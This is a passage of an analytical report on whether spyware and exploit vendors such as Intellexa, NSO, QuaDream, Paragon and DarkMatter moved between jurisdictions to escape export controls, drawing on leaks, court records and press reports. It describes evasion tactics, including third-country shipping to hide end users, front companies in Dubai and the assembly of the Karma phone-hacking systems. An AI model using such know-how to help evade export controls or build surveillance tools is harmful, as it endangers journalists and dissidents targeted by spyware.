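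Nexa later joined forces with Intellexa. Leaked correspondence described by ICIJ includes a letter from a lawyer for an unnamed French company in the alliance. The lawyer wrote that if the company combined surveillance equipment with other goods and sent it first to a third country, it did not have to declare the final user to the export authorities. This is a lawyer's reading of the rules and does not show that such a shipment took place. But it does show someone planning to avoid disclosing the final user, which is what a licensing officer most needs to know.

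### Intellexa in Cyprus

Tal Dilian, Intellexa's founder, set up business in Cyprus in 2008, long before the EU controlled intrusion tools. His first company there, Circles, sold phone surveillance to customers that included the Thai military and the United Arab Emirates. The relevant export control at the time was Israel's, which required exporters to get a licence from the defence ministry. ICIJ argues that the Cypriot base let Dilian sell without a licence while he continued to recruit former intelligence staff in Israel. ICIJ does not cite a document in which Dilian says this was his purpose, and he did not answer its questions.

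Circles reportedly made more than $100 million a year in sales at its peak. In 2014, Dilian and his partners sold it to an American private equity firm for a reported $130 million, and the firm merged it with NSO Group.

Much of what is known about the companies that followed comes from the Cyprus Confidential files, 3.6 million leaked records from Cypriot financial firms and a website company. ICIJ read more than 1,800 emails by Sara Hamou, some of them from an earlier leak. Hamou, a lawyer and Dilian's business partner and former wife, had sat on the boards of more than 20 companies tied to him. The European Parliament's committee of inquiry called her a "central figure" in the network.

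The companies met little scrutiny. In the summer of 2019, an accountant told Hamou that Cypriot standards required her to disclose who owned one of Dilian's firms, and that otherwise the auditor would have to add a formal reservation to the accounts. One of Hamou's executives asked whether they could leave it out. "Of course you can," the accountant replied. The audit contained neither the owner's name nor the reservation.

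Export licensing was no stricter. In 2023 a Cypriot official told parliament that his ministry had never issued a licence to export spyware, but retracted this under questioning. NSO Group has claimed to export from Cyprus, while the Cypriot government has denied ever granting it a licence. Both statements could be true if another company did the exporting.

ICIJ identified Maravilhas Solutions, which Hamou helped to register in November 2018, as a candidate. One of her colleagues told a bank that the company would improve and equip vehicles. One of its founders worked for Q Cyber Technologies, the company formed from the merger of Circles and NSO. A Q Cyber subsidiary soon hired Maravilhas to ship hardware to customers and install it. Within days, Maravilhas had billed the subsidiary $40,800 for a project in Singapore and over $100,000 for one in the United Arab Emirates. The next year,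 Maravilhas bought nearly $120,000 of goods from an Israeli company and shipped them to Belgium.

The Belgian shipment stayed within the EU, so it would not normally have needed an export licence. ICIJ accepts that an EU company may simply have been more convenient for such sales. Listed goods sent from Cyprus to Singapore or the Emirates did need a licence, but the invoices do not describe the equipment well enough to show whether it was on the list. They support ICIJ's suggestion that NSO exported through a company owned by its own employee, without proving that anyone broke the law.

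The Cypriot government may also have had a reason not to look closely at spyware vendors. ICIJ writes that it reportedly received access to spyware from companies connected to Dilian in return for letting them operate, which would make it both their licensing authority and their customer.

A scandal in Cyprus ended Dilian's stay there. In 2019 *Forbes* profiled him and a van, priced at $9 million, that could hack phones as it drove past. The publicity led to a police investigation in Cyprus. That same year, one of his companies had upgraded the Wi-Fi at Larnaca airport and installed three extra access points, which collected personal information from more than 9 million mobile devices. ICIJ says Intellexa was forced to move its operations to Greece after these revelations.

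Some of the companies abroad may have had yet another purpose, unrelated to export licences. In 2020 a former partner, Avi Rubinstein, sued in Tel Aviv, claiming that Dilian, Hamou and others had set up firms in seven countries and territories, including Ireland, Greece and the Czech Republic, to move assets out of his reach. The parties settled out of court, so no judge ruled on the claim.

### Intellexa in Greece

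After the move, Intellexa was subject to the same regulation but dealt with a different licensing office. A shipping declaration from December 2020 roughly dates the move. It shows that an Israeli company supplied 18 pallets of computer parts to Intellexa's company in Greece, and is among the evidence in *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web* (Vögele 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future. A former employee of Cytrox, the North Macedonian firm that first developed Predator, told journalists that Intellexa had set up a training centre for the spyware's operators in Athens after initially planning one in Skopje.

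In December 2022 the Greek government acknowledged that it had licensed Intellexa to sell Predator to Madagascar. A vendor with such a licence has not escaped export control, because it has applied to the competent authority under EU law and received permission.

The sale to Sudan is harder to document. Journalists reported in 2022 that Predator had reached the Rapid Support Forces, the militia that has since fought the Sudanese army in a civil war. The European Parliament committee found that the Greek government facilitated the export, which could mean that an official signed a licence or that the export went ahead without one.

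### American measures and the companies behind Predator

The United States acted where EU states had not. After the Entity List additions of July 2023, the Treasury sanctioned Dilian, Hamou and companies in Dilian's group on 5 March 2024. *Markets Matter* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024) notes that these were the first US sanctions against a spyware vendor. It describes sanctions as particularly useful against individuals who work through several companies and jurisdictions, a description that fits Dilian well. In September 2024 the Treasury sanctioned five more people and another company.

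At the end of December 2025, the Treasury removed three people, including Hamou, from its sanctions list after they asked it to reconsider. An American official said they had shown that they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. A designation can therefore give people a reason to leave a vendor, provided the Treasury can tell whether they have left.

The companies were harder to identify. Vögele found several new ones through a group of Czech firms already connected to Intellexa. The most important is PULSE FZCO, registered in a free zone in Dubai, whose website offers protection against cyber threats. Trade records show that it shipped equipment to three countries where Recorded Future had separately found signs of Predator.

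| Destination | Recipient | Date | Recorded value | Signs of Predator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | Directorate of Intelligence and Security | October 2023 | Low | From about a month later until at least June 2025 |
| Kazakhstan | Seven Hills, an importer | October 2023 | About $12.4 million | From late 2023 until at least August 2025 |
| Philippines | ComWorks, a mobile-services company | September 2023 | About $113,500 | In 2023; later use unclear |

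The records describe the goods in generic terms such as "data analysis", so the link to Predator is an inference from the dates and the recipients. Vögele calls PULSE FZCO a likely front company. The trade data also don't show where the equipment came from. If someone first sent listed items from Greece or the Czech Republic to Dubai, that shipment needed an EU licence regardless of where the items went next.

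The timing suggests a possible link to the American measures. The three shipments left two or three months after the Entity List decision, and the websites of PULSE FZCO and three other newly found companies went live between 8 and 26 March 2024, starting three days after the Treasury's sanctions. But PULSE FZCO was already trading in 2023, so at least one of the four companies existed before the sanctions. Intellexa had also used layers of companies long before the United States took any interest in it, so the sanctions may have sped up an existing practice.

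The company's staff seem to have moved much less than its paperwork. Vögele partly identified four employees, whose work includes infrastructure, software development and IT support. Three are probably in Greece and one is in North Macedonia. A sales or shipping company can be set up in Dubai with an address and a bank account, but experienced developers are harder to relocate because they have homes and families, and they are harder to replace.

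Predator remained in use. In 2025, systems that Vögele attributes to customers in Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan, Angola and Mongolia were still communicating with servers connected to Intellexa. Those he attributes to customers in Egypt, Trinidad and Tobago, and Botswana stopped between March and June. He found less Predator infrastructure in 2025 than in 2024 and takes this as a sign that activity had slowed. He also warns that Intellexa had begun to hide its servers better and that some customers may have moved to systems he could not see, so activity may not have slowed.

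### The Greek criminal case

Greece, which had hosted the company, imposed the heaviest penalty so far. In March 2022 the Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis revealed that Predator had infected his phone. Some months later Nikos Androulakis, leader of the opposition party PASOK, announced that he had been targeted with it too. The operation turned out to have targeted more than 90 public figures. The Greek state has always denied buying or using Predator, and in July 2024 the Supreme Court cleared the intelligence service and political officials of wrongdoing.

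On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted Dilian and Hamou, along with Felix Bitzios, a former Intellexa shareholder and deputy administrator, and Yiannis Lavranos, who owned the firm through which Predator allegedly reached Greece. Dnews' *Greece convicts spyware figures in 'Predatorgate' scandal* gives the sentences as 126 years and eight months each. Citizen Lab's *Intellexa Founder, Three Others Sentenced to 8 Years in Prison* (2026) gives eight years, presumably the part they would have to serve. The court suspended the sentences pending appeal. Prosecutors have also called for a wider investigation of the four and at least eight other people, covering possible espionage and the involvement of foreign states.

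The convictions were for illegal access to private communications and breaches of data-protection law, not for export-control offences. A licensing offence depends on where the exporter is and what crosses the border, and Intellexa had arranged its companies to make both hard to establish. But hacking a phone in Athens is a crime in Greece wherever the seller has its registered office. Vendors therefore cannot easily escape the law of the victim's country by relocating, although that law helps only victims whose courts are willing to act. Predator's targets in Sudan or Egypt have little prospect of a similar trial.

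### Did these vendors leave the control regime?

Most stayed in the EU. Hacking Team considered leaving but stayed, FinFisher's managers worked in Munich until the firm collapsed, and Intellexa moved from one EU state to another. Export Compliance Daily's *Germany charges spyware firm with violating dual-use export controls* (2023) reports that when members of the European Parliament called for tighter enforcement of spyware export rules in May 2023, they singled out Cyprus, Greece and Bulgaria. All three had been bound by the same control list as Germany since 2015.

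Lenient licensing describes only some of what happened in Europe. Greece did license the sale to Madagascar. In Cyprus, the problem was more that nobody seemed to check who was exporting what. According to prosecutors, Bulgaria gave FinFisher no permission, and FinFisher's managers used a Bulgarian company to disguise an unlicensed sale. A stricter rule about whom to license would have changed the outcome in Greece, but perhaps not in Cyprus or Bulgaria.

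Dubai is the main exception. Advanced Middle East Systems and PULSE FZCO both put a seller or shipper there, outside the EU and the Wassenaar Arrangement. There is no good evidence that the developers followed in either case. Staying in Europe had advantages for the developers and for their employers, who could hire there, sell to EU governments without an export licence and present themselves to other customers as European companies.

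Each EU country issues its own export licences, and a vendor can choose where to set up the company that applies for one. This made it easier for vendors to stay in the EU. Germany's government told parliament in 2019 that it had issued no permits for intrusion software in more than four years, but a vendor that could get a permit in Greece had little reason to leave the EU for Dubai.

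## Where did Israeli vendors go after November 2021?

Israeli vendors have only one licensing authority, the defence ministry's Defense Export Control Agency (DECA), while vendors in the EU can choose among 27. When DECA became much stricter at the end of 2021, the whole Israeli industry therefore faced the change at once. In November 2021, Israel shortened its list of approved destinations and the United States put NSO Group and Candiru on its Entity List. No other episode comes as close to a natural experiment on whether tighter controls stop vendors or move them, but the effects of the two measures are hard to separate from each other, from the scandal under way at the time, and from the war that began less than two years later.

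### What the list of 37 countries allowed

In November 2021 Israel's defense ministry cut its list of approved destinations for cyber exports from 102 countries to 37. Orbach (2021) broke the story in *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE*, for the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Mexico and Morocco came off the list. The United States, Canada, ten other countries and every EU state except Hungary and Poland stayed on, so Cyprus, Greece and Spain were still approved.

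Press accounts disagree about what the list allowed. Orbach described it as the countries companies could sell to. The Hacker News (2021) wrote that Israel had cut off 65 countries. According to The Record's *Israel restricts cyberweapons export list by two-thirds, from 102 to 37 countries*, companies could "freely sell" to the 37 and had to apply for a special licence to sell anywhere else.

According to the Israel Ministry of Defense's translation of the *Defense Export Control Law, 5766-2007* (2007), a vendor needs a marketing licence before it promotes a product abroad or negotiates with a buyer, and an export licence before it delivers anything. The ministry's Defense Export Controls Agency (DECA) can waive the marketing licence, and in 2018 it did so for many unclassified products going to 102 countries. Globes' *Israel's Defense Ministry eases arms export rules* lists cyber systems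 among them. For these products, a vendor could now quote a price without waiting 120 days for a marketing licence, but it could not sign a binding contract until DECA approved the deal.

The ministry later confirmed that the same arrangement covered spyware. *Israel eases rules on cyber weapons exports despite criticism* (Cohen and Rabinovitch, 2019), a Reuters report, quotes the ministry as saying that companies using the exemption still needed an export licence. A lawyer for Israeli cyber firms told Reuters that the change shortened approval by up to four months.

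In 2022, an Israeli vendor that wanted to sell phone spyware to the Spanish police could start talks at once and apply for an export licence when the terms were clear. To sell to the Mexican police, it needed a marketing licence before the first meeting and had to apply separately for an export licence after negotiating. DECA could refuse an export licence for either sale, even if it had granted the marketing licence for Mexico.

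On this reading, the cut returned 65 countries to the procedure that had applied everywhere until 2018, rather than banning sales to them. NSO had become one of the world's leading vendors under that procedure. The statute also lets DECA waive export licences, so The Record's version is legally possible. But Globes' *Export controls strangling Israel's cyberattack industry*, from April 2022, again describes the list as an exemption from marketing licences, although it counts 38 countries and dates the change to January 2022. No official text settles the point. The ministry told Calcalist that Israel does not disclose its policy on supervising defence exports.

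DECA's refusals mattered far more than the list. Globes reported that people in the industry had expected to apply case by case for sales to the countries removed from the list, but by April 2022 DECA had almost stopped issuing licences for them. Industry sources said that reviews, which normally took about 45 days, now took months and mostly ended without approval, and that DECA had cancelled some existing permits before they expired. Even being on the list may not have been enough, since in April 2023 Globes named India, one of the 37 listed countries, among those for which DECA had refused new sales.

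### Closures and layoffs

Nemesis, a small vendor that had tried to compete with NSO in phone spyware, closed in April 2022. Several senior people in the industry told Globes that DECA had refused it licences for countries in South America and Africa, and kept postponing decisions on other sales until the company could no longer afford its programmers. Their account is the most direct evidence linking licensing to a closure, but they wanted DECA to relent, and Nemesis itself did not comment.

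NSO dismissed 150 employees in August 2022, and Cognyte, a larger surveillance company, closed its hacking division. QuaDream, which had fallen out with its Cypriot sales company, told its 40 remaining employees on 16 April 2023 that it was shutting down. Globes counted three closures and hundreds of layoffs across the industry by then.

QuaDream had given its own explanation a month earlier, in its defence against a former employee's labour court claim. It said the industry's crisis began with the public exposure of several vendors from 2018 onwards, leading up to the American listing of NSO and Candiru. It then blamed the cut from 102 countries to 37 for "a severe financial crisis in the entire industry". It also mentioned a sharp but unspecified setback to its own business in November 2022. QuaDream had an obvious interest in blaming the government for its layoffs, but the defence is a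 formal statement under the company's own name, which is rare in this industry.

Citizen Lab published its report on QuaDream's spyware about a week before the company closed. The report may have prompted the closure, but it cannot explain the company's decline, since QuaDream had already been laying off staff for months.

QuaDream's history also helps separate the effects of the Israeli measure from those of the American one. The United States had not put QuaDream on the Entity List, and the company at first benefited from NSO's disgrace. Globes reports that a QuaDream sales team visited Morocco within days of the first press reports about NSO in July 2021, and describes NSO's listing as a golden opportunity for QuaDream to win customers. But DECA then stopped approving sales to most of QuaDream's markets, which were in the Middle East, Africa and East Asia.

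Like QuaDream, Paragon was Israeli, answered to the same agency and was not on the Entity List. From the beginning, it had sold only to democracies in Western Europe and North America. In April 2023, as QuaDream closed, Paragon employed about 200 people and was thought to have fifteen customers. The contrast suggests that QuaDream failed because it lost customers outside the approved countries. But this compares only two companies, and Paragon had other advantages. It had raised tens of millions of dollars from investors, including the former prime minister Ehud Barak, and its product was more limited, extracting messages from chat apps but not switching on a phone's camera or microphone.

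The listing seems to have hurt the two listed companies more by damaging their reputation than by cutting off American supplies. Industry sources told Israel Hayom for its April 2025 investigation, *How the US led to Israel's offensive cyber collapse*, that the listing had few direct consequences but drove away customers and employees. Some people left the companies off their résumés. The newspaper also reported that in 2022 the Israeli government considered buying NSO and placing it inside a state arms company or an intelligence agency, but decided against it.

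Israel Hayom also cites unnamed media reports that Israel had 18 companies of this kind in 2021 and only six by 2023. That is a drop of 12, but Globes counted only three closures in April 2023. The other companies may have closed later that year, been absorbed by a buyer, changed their products or gone abroad, or the reports may have used different definitions. The starting figure also varies by source. The Record cites an Atlantic Council count from November 2021 of 27 Israeli companies selling surveillance and hacking tools.

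### Engineers who went abroad

NSO, Candiru and Paragon remained Israeli companies, and Nemesis and QuaDream closed without relocating. Individual engineers were more mobile. In April 2023 Globes wrote that dozens of people who had developed spyware or searched for software flaws were believed to have left Israel in the previous couple of years. It said they had gone to countries including Greece, Cyprus, Macedonia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and were developing competing products for foreign companies. The article names no source for the number. The period it covers also begins some months before November 2021, so some of these people may have left before either measure existed.

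A former intelligence official told Israel Hayom that Israel has perhaps a few dozen vulnerability researchers, the specialists who find the flaws that exploits depend on. If so, a vendor could lose most of its ability to break into new phones when a single team resigns.

The best-documented teams went to Barcelona. La Marea's *‘Hackers’ israelíes especializados en ‘software’ espía se trasladan a Barcelona, según ‘Haaretz’* (2024) summarises a December 2024 report on them by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. One team moved to Spain more than a year before that report to help found a company called Defense Prime. The team's leader was NSO's first researcher and had worked on the original versions of Pegasus. Another team arrived in late 2024 from Singapore, where it had worked for BlueOcean, an exploit company owned by a former Israeli air force officer. An industry executive told Haaretz that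 there were about six such elite Israeli groups and that half of them had moved to Spain.

BlueOcean's former researchers were already in Singapore before they moved to Barcelona, so Israel's cut cannot have been the immediate reason for their move. The move also fits poorly with the idea that such people simply look for the weakest law, because Singapore has adopted the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists without being a member, while Spain belongs to both the Arrangement and the EU.

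Money is one likely attraction. In 2023 Haaretz reported that a new Israeli-American start-up in Barcelona had advertised for a senior vulnerability researcher, offering double what Israeli firms in the same trade paid and the cost of moving the whole family. An unnamed expert quoted in Ara (2026), a Catalan newspaper, attributed the boom in Barcelona to "affordable living conditions and little government oversight".

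Ara was reporting on a private conference for exploit companies in Barcelona on 14 January 2026, advertised with a promise of "sun, prawns, and spyware". The organiser, Epsilon, is a Barcelona company, and one of its partners has links to several Israeli firms. Obliviate, another participant, has offices in Barcelona and Israel. The Catalan cybersecurity agency, the city council and the regional police said they had not known about the event. Their lack of knowledge fits the expert's remark about oversight, but the national government is responsible for export licensing, and Ara does not report how it treats these companies.

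| Destination | Among Israel's 37 countries? | Who reports Israelis moving there |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Yes | La Marea, Israel Hayom, Ara |
| Cyprus | Yes | Globes, Israel Hayom |
| Greece | Yes | Globes |
| Malta | Yes | Israel Hayom |
| Singapore | No | Globes, Israel Hayom |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Globes, Israel Hayom |
| North Macedonia | No | Globes |

Israel's list names the countries where a vendor's customers may be, so a company in Tel Aviv could already market its products to the governments of Cyprus, Greece and Spain without moving there. Moving could still help a company that wanted to sell to Saudi Arabia or Mexico, because it would apply to the Cypriot, Greek or Spanish authorities instead of DECA. Intellexa's case shows that Greece, at least, was willing to license such sales. Neither La Marea nor Ara names a customer of the Barcelona companies, so it is impossible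 to say whether those companies sell to countries that DECA would have refused.

On paper, Israel's export law still applies to Israeli engineers who move abroad. Israeli citizens need a licence to market defence equipment, whether in Israel or abroad, and to provide a "defense service" abroad, a term that includes design and development. Defence equipment includes items on the Wassenaar dual-use list if they are meant for armies, police forces or intelligence agencies. An Israeli who writes spyware in Barcelona for a foreign police force would therefore seem to need DECA's permission, and could face up to three years in prison for working without it, or five in severe circumstances.

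In practice the rule appears to have little effect. Globes describes Israelis who develop competing systems overseas as "evading DECA's supervision", and neither it nor Israel Hayom mentions any prosecutions of them. DECA can demand documents from companies on its register and enter their premises, but those powers are of little use against a foreign employer.

The rule on what leaves the country has more effect. Globes pointed out in 2022 that founders who closed an Israeli company and reopened abroad would have to give up the code they had developed in Israel, because exporting it required a permit. The new company would have to start again from what its engineers remembered. A team of vulnerability researchers would lose less than a spyware vendor, because it must keep finding new flaws anyway. This may be one reason the named teams in Barcelona are mostly exploit developers rather than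 complete spyware vendors.

New companies have also appeared in Israel itself. SigmaLive's *Israel's new Zero-Click Cyber doctrine and Cyprus' role*, a short Cypriot news item, describes Radiant Research Labs, whose leaders served in Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit. In less than three years, Radiant had developed about ten systems, some of which can break into a device without any action by the user. It reportedly works almost exclusively with democratic states. If that is accurate, its founders responded to the new conditions by staying in Israel and choosing customers whom DECA would approve, much as Paragon had done in anticipation of them.

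### American buyers

In the largest transaction, in December 2024, the American private equity firm AE Industrial Partners agreed to buy Paragon for $500 million upfront and another $400 million if Paragon met business targets, according to Ynetnews. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had already signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in 2024, which it reactivated in 2025. Early in 2025, Paragon ended its dealings with its Italian customers after a scandal over the surveillance of journalists and activists. Italy is one of Israel's 37 approved countries, so approval is no guarantee against abuse.

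*How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that the American firm Integrity Partners acquired Candiru for $30 million in April 2025. That is a thirtieth of Paragon's maximum sale price. The Entity List may explain some of the difference, but the two companies also differed in their products and customers, and no public valuation separates the effects of these factors.

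According to Calcalist, the Candiru deal was meant to "bypass US sanctions". It had not done so a year later. Candiru, now called Saito Tech, was still on the Entity List at the end of April 2026, although it had paid a Washington law firm between 2021 and 2024 to seek its removal. An American firm could buy it anyway because the Entity List does not forbid Americans to own a listed company. Graham and colleagues regard this as an enforcement gap.

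NSO also came under American ownership in October 2025, when it confirmed that a group of American investors had taken control. The American defence contractor L3Harris had earlier negotiated to buy NSO but withdrew after a senior White House official expressed concern about the deal, Israel Hayom reports. An American fund had already bought the company once, in 2014, seven years before the listing.

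American investment in the trade appears to have grown more generally. Graham and colleagues found 31 American investors in spyware companies in 2024, against 11 in their data up to 2023. The first edition of their dataset listed 12, including L3Harris, which they later removed because it did not fit their definition of an investor. With the increase, the United States overtook Israel as the country with the most investors. The figures are numbers of investors, not dollars, so a large fund counts the same as a minor shareholder. Part of the rise may come from the second edition's wider search, although the researchers date all twenty of the new American investors to 2024.

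These purchases are almost the opposite of relocation to a permissive state. Paragon and Candiru remained Israeli companies after their sales, so DECA still licensed their exports from Israel. Their new owners were also subject to American law, which gave Washington another basis for jurisdiction. Vögele sees the whole industry dividing, with some sanctioned companies seeking legitimacy through acquisitions while others shift towards regions with weaker oversight. Candiru and NSO fit the first description, and Intellexa, with its companies in Dubai, fits the second.

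### Other reasons for leaving or closing

The American and Israeli measures may well have been connected. Orbach could not establish whether the ministry had shortened its list because it knew that the United States was about to act. The Record noted that Israeli and French officials had met secretly, about a week before the list changed, to discuss the alleged use of NSO's spyware against President Macron. Israel Hayom's sources say that the American listing surprised the ministry, which then tightened its supervision, hoping to reassure Washington.

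Israel tightened its controls again on 5 December 2021, four days before an American summit on democracy. Its export control agency, DECA, published a stricter version of the declaration that foreign governments must sign before it licenses a cyber sale (Kogosowski, 2021, *Israel tightens cyber export supervision, ahead of US Summit for Democracy*). If Israel was acting largely under American pressure, some of the Entity List's effect on companies such as Nemesis, which the United States never listed, came through DECA's refusals to license their sales.

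Dates help rule out some rival explanations. The Israeli government announced its plan to limit the courts' powers in January 2023, and the war in Gaza began that October. Nemesis had closed and NSO had dismissed 150 people before either event. QuaDream closed during the dispute over the courts, but its layoffs had started earlier. The dates are less helpful in explaining emigration. Globes's sources said in April 2023 that the plan for the courts had encouraged more people to leave, and most of the reports about Barcelona date from after the war began. But the advertisement for a researcher there appeared a couple of months before the war, so the war cannot have started the movement to Spain.

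The war also gave some engineers a reason or an obligation to stay in Israel. About 50 Paragon employees reported for reserve duty with Unit 8200 after the attacks of 7 October 2023, and the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, asked at least two vendors for urgent help, according to Israel Hayom.

American visa policy also put pressure on individuals. Israel Hayom reports that the United States cancelled the visas of 13 people in the industry, most of them Israelis, in February 2024. In another round that September, it reports, hundreds of employees of Israeli vendors, including junior staff, were told to bring their passports to the American embassy to have their visas removed. The figure of hundreds comes from unnamed sources, and the embassy declined to discuss individual cases. The newspaper expects the policy to drive more people abroad. It could equally drive them out of the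 industry, because moving to a country such as Cyprus does not restore a lost American visa. An engineer who still has a visa might well prefer a little-known company in Barcelona to a famous one in Israel.

Much of the evidence for an exodus comes from people who were campaigning for looser licensing. "An entire industry is being starved," an anonymous executive told Globes in 2022, and another claimed that anyone could open a company abroad within five minutes. People in the same campaign also warned that Israeli know-how would reach China and Iran through Singapore and the Emirates. They knew the industry well and may have been right, but they were predicting what would happen if DECA did not give way, which is weaker evidence than companies actually leaving. The Globes article also listed Memento Labs, Hacking Team's successor, among the companies that European regulation had put out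 of business, although it was still selling spyware in 2025.

Nemesis and QuaDream closed, NSO cut its staff, and Paragon, Candiru and NSO came under American ownership. At least two identifiable teams set up in Barcelona, one of them from Singapore. The larger claims, that dozens of engineers emigrated and that half of the elite groups are now in Spain, have weaker support because they rest on unnamed sources and nobody has published a list that others could check.

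Israel may now loosen its rules again. A committee led by a former director-general of the defence ministry has recommended "significantly expanding" the list of countries exempt from marketing licences for unclassified products, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Advances Major Reform to Boost Defense Exports*. The announcement does not mention spyware. If the change does cover spyware, and DECA also starts approving sales to the countries it has been refusing, whether the engineers in Barcelona return would be better evidence of why they left than their former employers' statements.

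## Did exploit brokers and individual hackers move too?

The Israeli teams in Barcelona mostly find software flaws and write exploits. That business is easier to move than a spyware service, which has to run servers, train operators and keep its customers' systems working. An exploit is a small amount of code and the knowledge behind it, so one person can write it at home, send it abroad in an encrypted file, and take most of the business with them if they emigrate.

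Software makers keep repairing flaws, so the ability to find new ones is worth more than a stock of existing exploits. *Crash (exploit) and burn*, an Atlantic Council study (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), reports that different researchers increasingly find the same flaws, so a government that buys an exploit can almost never be sure that nobody else has it. An official who blocks one researcher's sale may therefore only send the buyer to another.

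### VUPEN and Zerodium

VUPEN was a French company that sold zero-day exploits to government agencies, including the US National Security Agency (NSA). Its founders filed papers to close it in May 2015. On 23 July one of them, Chaouki Bekrar, launched Zerodium, an American exploit broker.

The dates would fit a move to escape export controls. The EU began applying the Wassenaar entries on intrusion tools four months before the founders filed to close VUPEN. The United States was also a Wassenaar member, but in 2015 it had only proposed a rule, as Ruohonen and Kimppa recount. A broker that moved from France to the United States that year therefore left a country where the controls were in force for one where they were not yet.

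Bekrar gave a different reason for starting Zerodium. In Vice's *Controversial Zero Day Exploits Seller Launches New Premium Bug Bounty Program*, he said that security researchers were frustrated by "the lack of decent rewards" for serious flaws, and that no existing programme bought the most valuable ones. This explains why he became a broker, but he did not tell Vice why VUPEN closed or why he chose the United States.

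Export rules don't obviously explain the move. From France, VUPEN could sell inside the EU without an export licence, and the general EU licence that covered FinFisher's sales to the United States would presumably have covered VUPEN's too. The control could have hurt VUPEN only if it had customers elsewhere, and its full customer list isn't public. Moving to the United States didn't look like a way to avoid export rules in July 2015 either. Vice warned that the proposed American rule might require researchers and companies to get licences to sell exploits, and nobody could have known then that it would not take effect for almost seven years.

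VUPEN also had commercial reasons to change course. Its website had been practically empty since 2014. Endgame, an earlier seller of exploits, had left the market, calling it "a crummy business to be in". The NSA had budgeted $25 million to buy flaws, which would attract a seller to the United States regardless of French law. Without a document like the Hacking Team email, the timing is weak evidence that the export control drove VUPEN out.

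The move also changed less than it would have for a spyware vendor. Zerodium offered to buy exploits from researchers around the world and sell customers a subscription to them. The researchers could stay where they were, and their own countries' laws still applied to what they sent Zerodium. Only the company and its founders changed jurisdiction, so the main legal difference was which government could license the sale to the final customer.

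### DarkMatter and the 2021 agreement

In September 2021 three former members of the US armed forces, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, settled criminal charges over hacking they had done for the government of the United Arab Emirates. Baier and Adams had also worked in American intelligence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) includes a statement of facts that all three accepted as true. The agreement refers to their Emirati employer only as "U.A.E. CO", which journalists have identified as the cybersecurity company DarkMatter.

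The three had first done this work lawfully. From about 2009, an American company helped an Emirati intelligence agency with hacking operations under a contract code-named Raven. American arms-export rules treat such help as a "defense service", a term that covers helping foreigners design, develop, operate or use controlled military and intelligence equipment. An American needs the State Department's approval to provide a defense service anywhere in the world, and the company had that approval. In return, the Emirati side promised not to target Americans and not to pass on what it received without American consent.

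Around the end of 2015 the UAE moved the work to DarkMatter, which did not have enough hacking expertise of its own and so hired the Raven managers at higher pay. They did the same job in the same building, on the same terminals. Their old employer had warned them, orally and in writing, that Americans could not lawfully do this work for DarkMatter without a new licence, but none of them applied for one.

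Freed from the licence conditions, they expanded the operation. In May 2016 Baier paid an American company about $750,000 for an exploit that could break into a phone without any action by the owner. On its own, the exploit collected no data, showed a notification on the victim's screen, and might have let the victim trace the attack. DarkMatter's staff added software to extract data, a console for the operators and a chain of anonymous servers, and called the result Karma.

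The phone's maker updated its operating system around September 2016, which made Karma less effective. In October Baier paid another American company more than $1.3 million for a package that included a better exploit. His team built Karma 2 around that exploit, and it succeeded in 90 to 95 per cent of attempts until another update made it less effective in August 2017. The buyer had to build a system around an exploit and replace it within months, even though the exploit itself may be easy to move.

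The law also treated the exploit code in these two purchases differently from Americans' work on the systems that used it. The second seller told Baier that its exploit was "EAR99", a catch-all category of goods that exporters can usually ship without a licence. If that was correct, the code could lawfully leave the United States. In August 2019, however, the State Department concluded that the complete Karma systems were electronic intelligence equipment under the arms-export rules, so Americans needed a licence to help build or run them. The settlement covers only the three men, not the companies that sold them the exploits.

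| Defendant | Last post at the American company | Hacking work at DarkMatter | Agreed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Baier | General manager, Middle East and North Africa | January 2016 to November 2019 | $750,000 |
| Ryan Adams | Mission director and manager | January 2016 to December 2017 | $600,000 |
| Daniel Gericke | Project leader | January 2016 to November 2018 | $335,000 |

Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms, and none of the men went to prison. They had to leave their Emirati jobs within 60 days, and they can never again work for the UAE's security services or for companies that hack on their behalf. They also gave up any future American security clearance. During the three years, they needed approval for any job connected with hacking.

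American export controls did not directly cause the move to DarkMatter. The American company had a licence and was using it, but the UAE took the contract away. The UAE may have wanted a supplier free of the American conditions, though the agreement does not give its reasons. The people involved hardly moved, since they were already in the UAE, but when they changed employers they stopped working under the American company's licence.

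### Operation Zero and the Williams case

Operation Zero is an exploit broker in St Petersburg that buys flaws in widely used software, much of it American. Between 2022 and 2025 it bought eight exploit components from Peter Williams, an Australian who was a general manager at an American defence contractor. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber tools* (2026) identifies the contractor as Trenchant, owned by L3Harris, which once negotiated to buy NSO. Trenchant meant to sell the tools only to the US government and selected allies.

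On 24 February 2026 a court in Washington sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison for stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026). He had signed contracts with the broker and sent it the components in encrypted form. The US attorney in the case put the price at "up to $4 million" in cryptocurrency, but the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) puts the payments at $1.3 million, the sum the court ordered him to forfeit. The contracts may have promised more than he received. Williams admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million.

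This was theft rather than relocation, since Trenchant did not move its business to Russia and Williams did not need to emigrate to supply a Russian broker. Tighter control over access to the code inside the company might have stopped him. A stricter export licence would hardly have done so, because he was already hiding the sales from his employer. The broker also wanted his continuing help, since the contracts provided for periodic payments for follow-on support.

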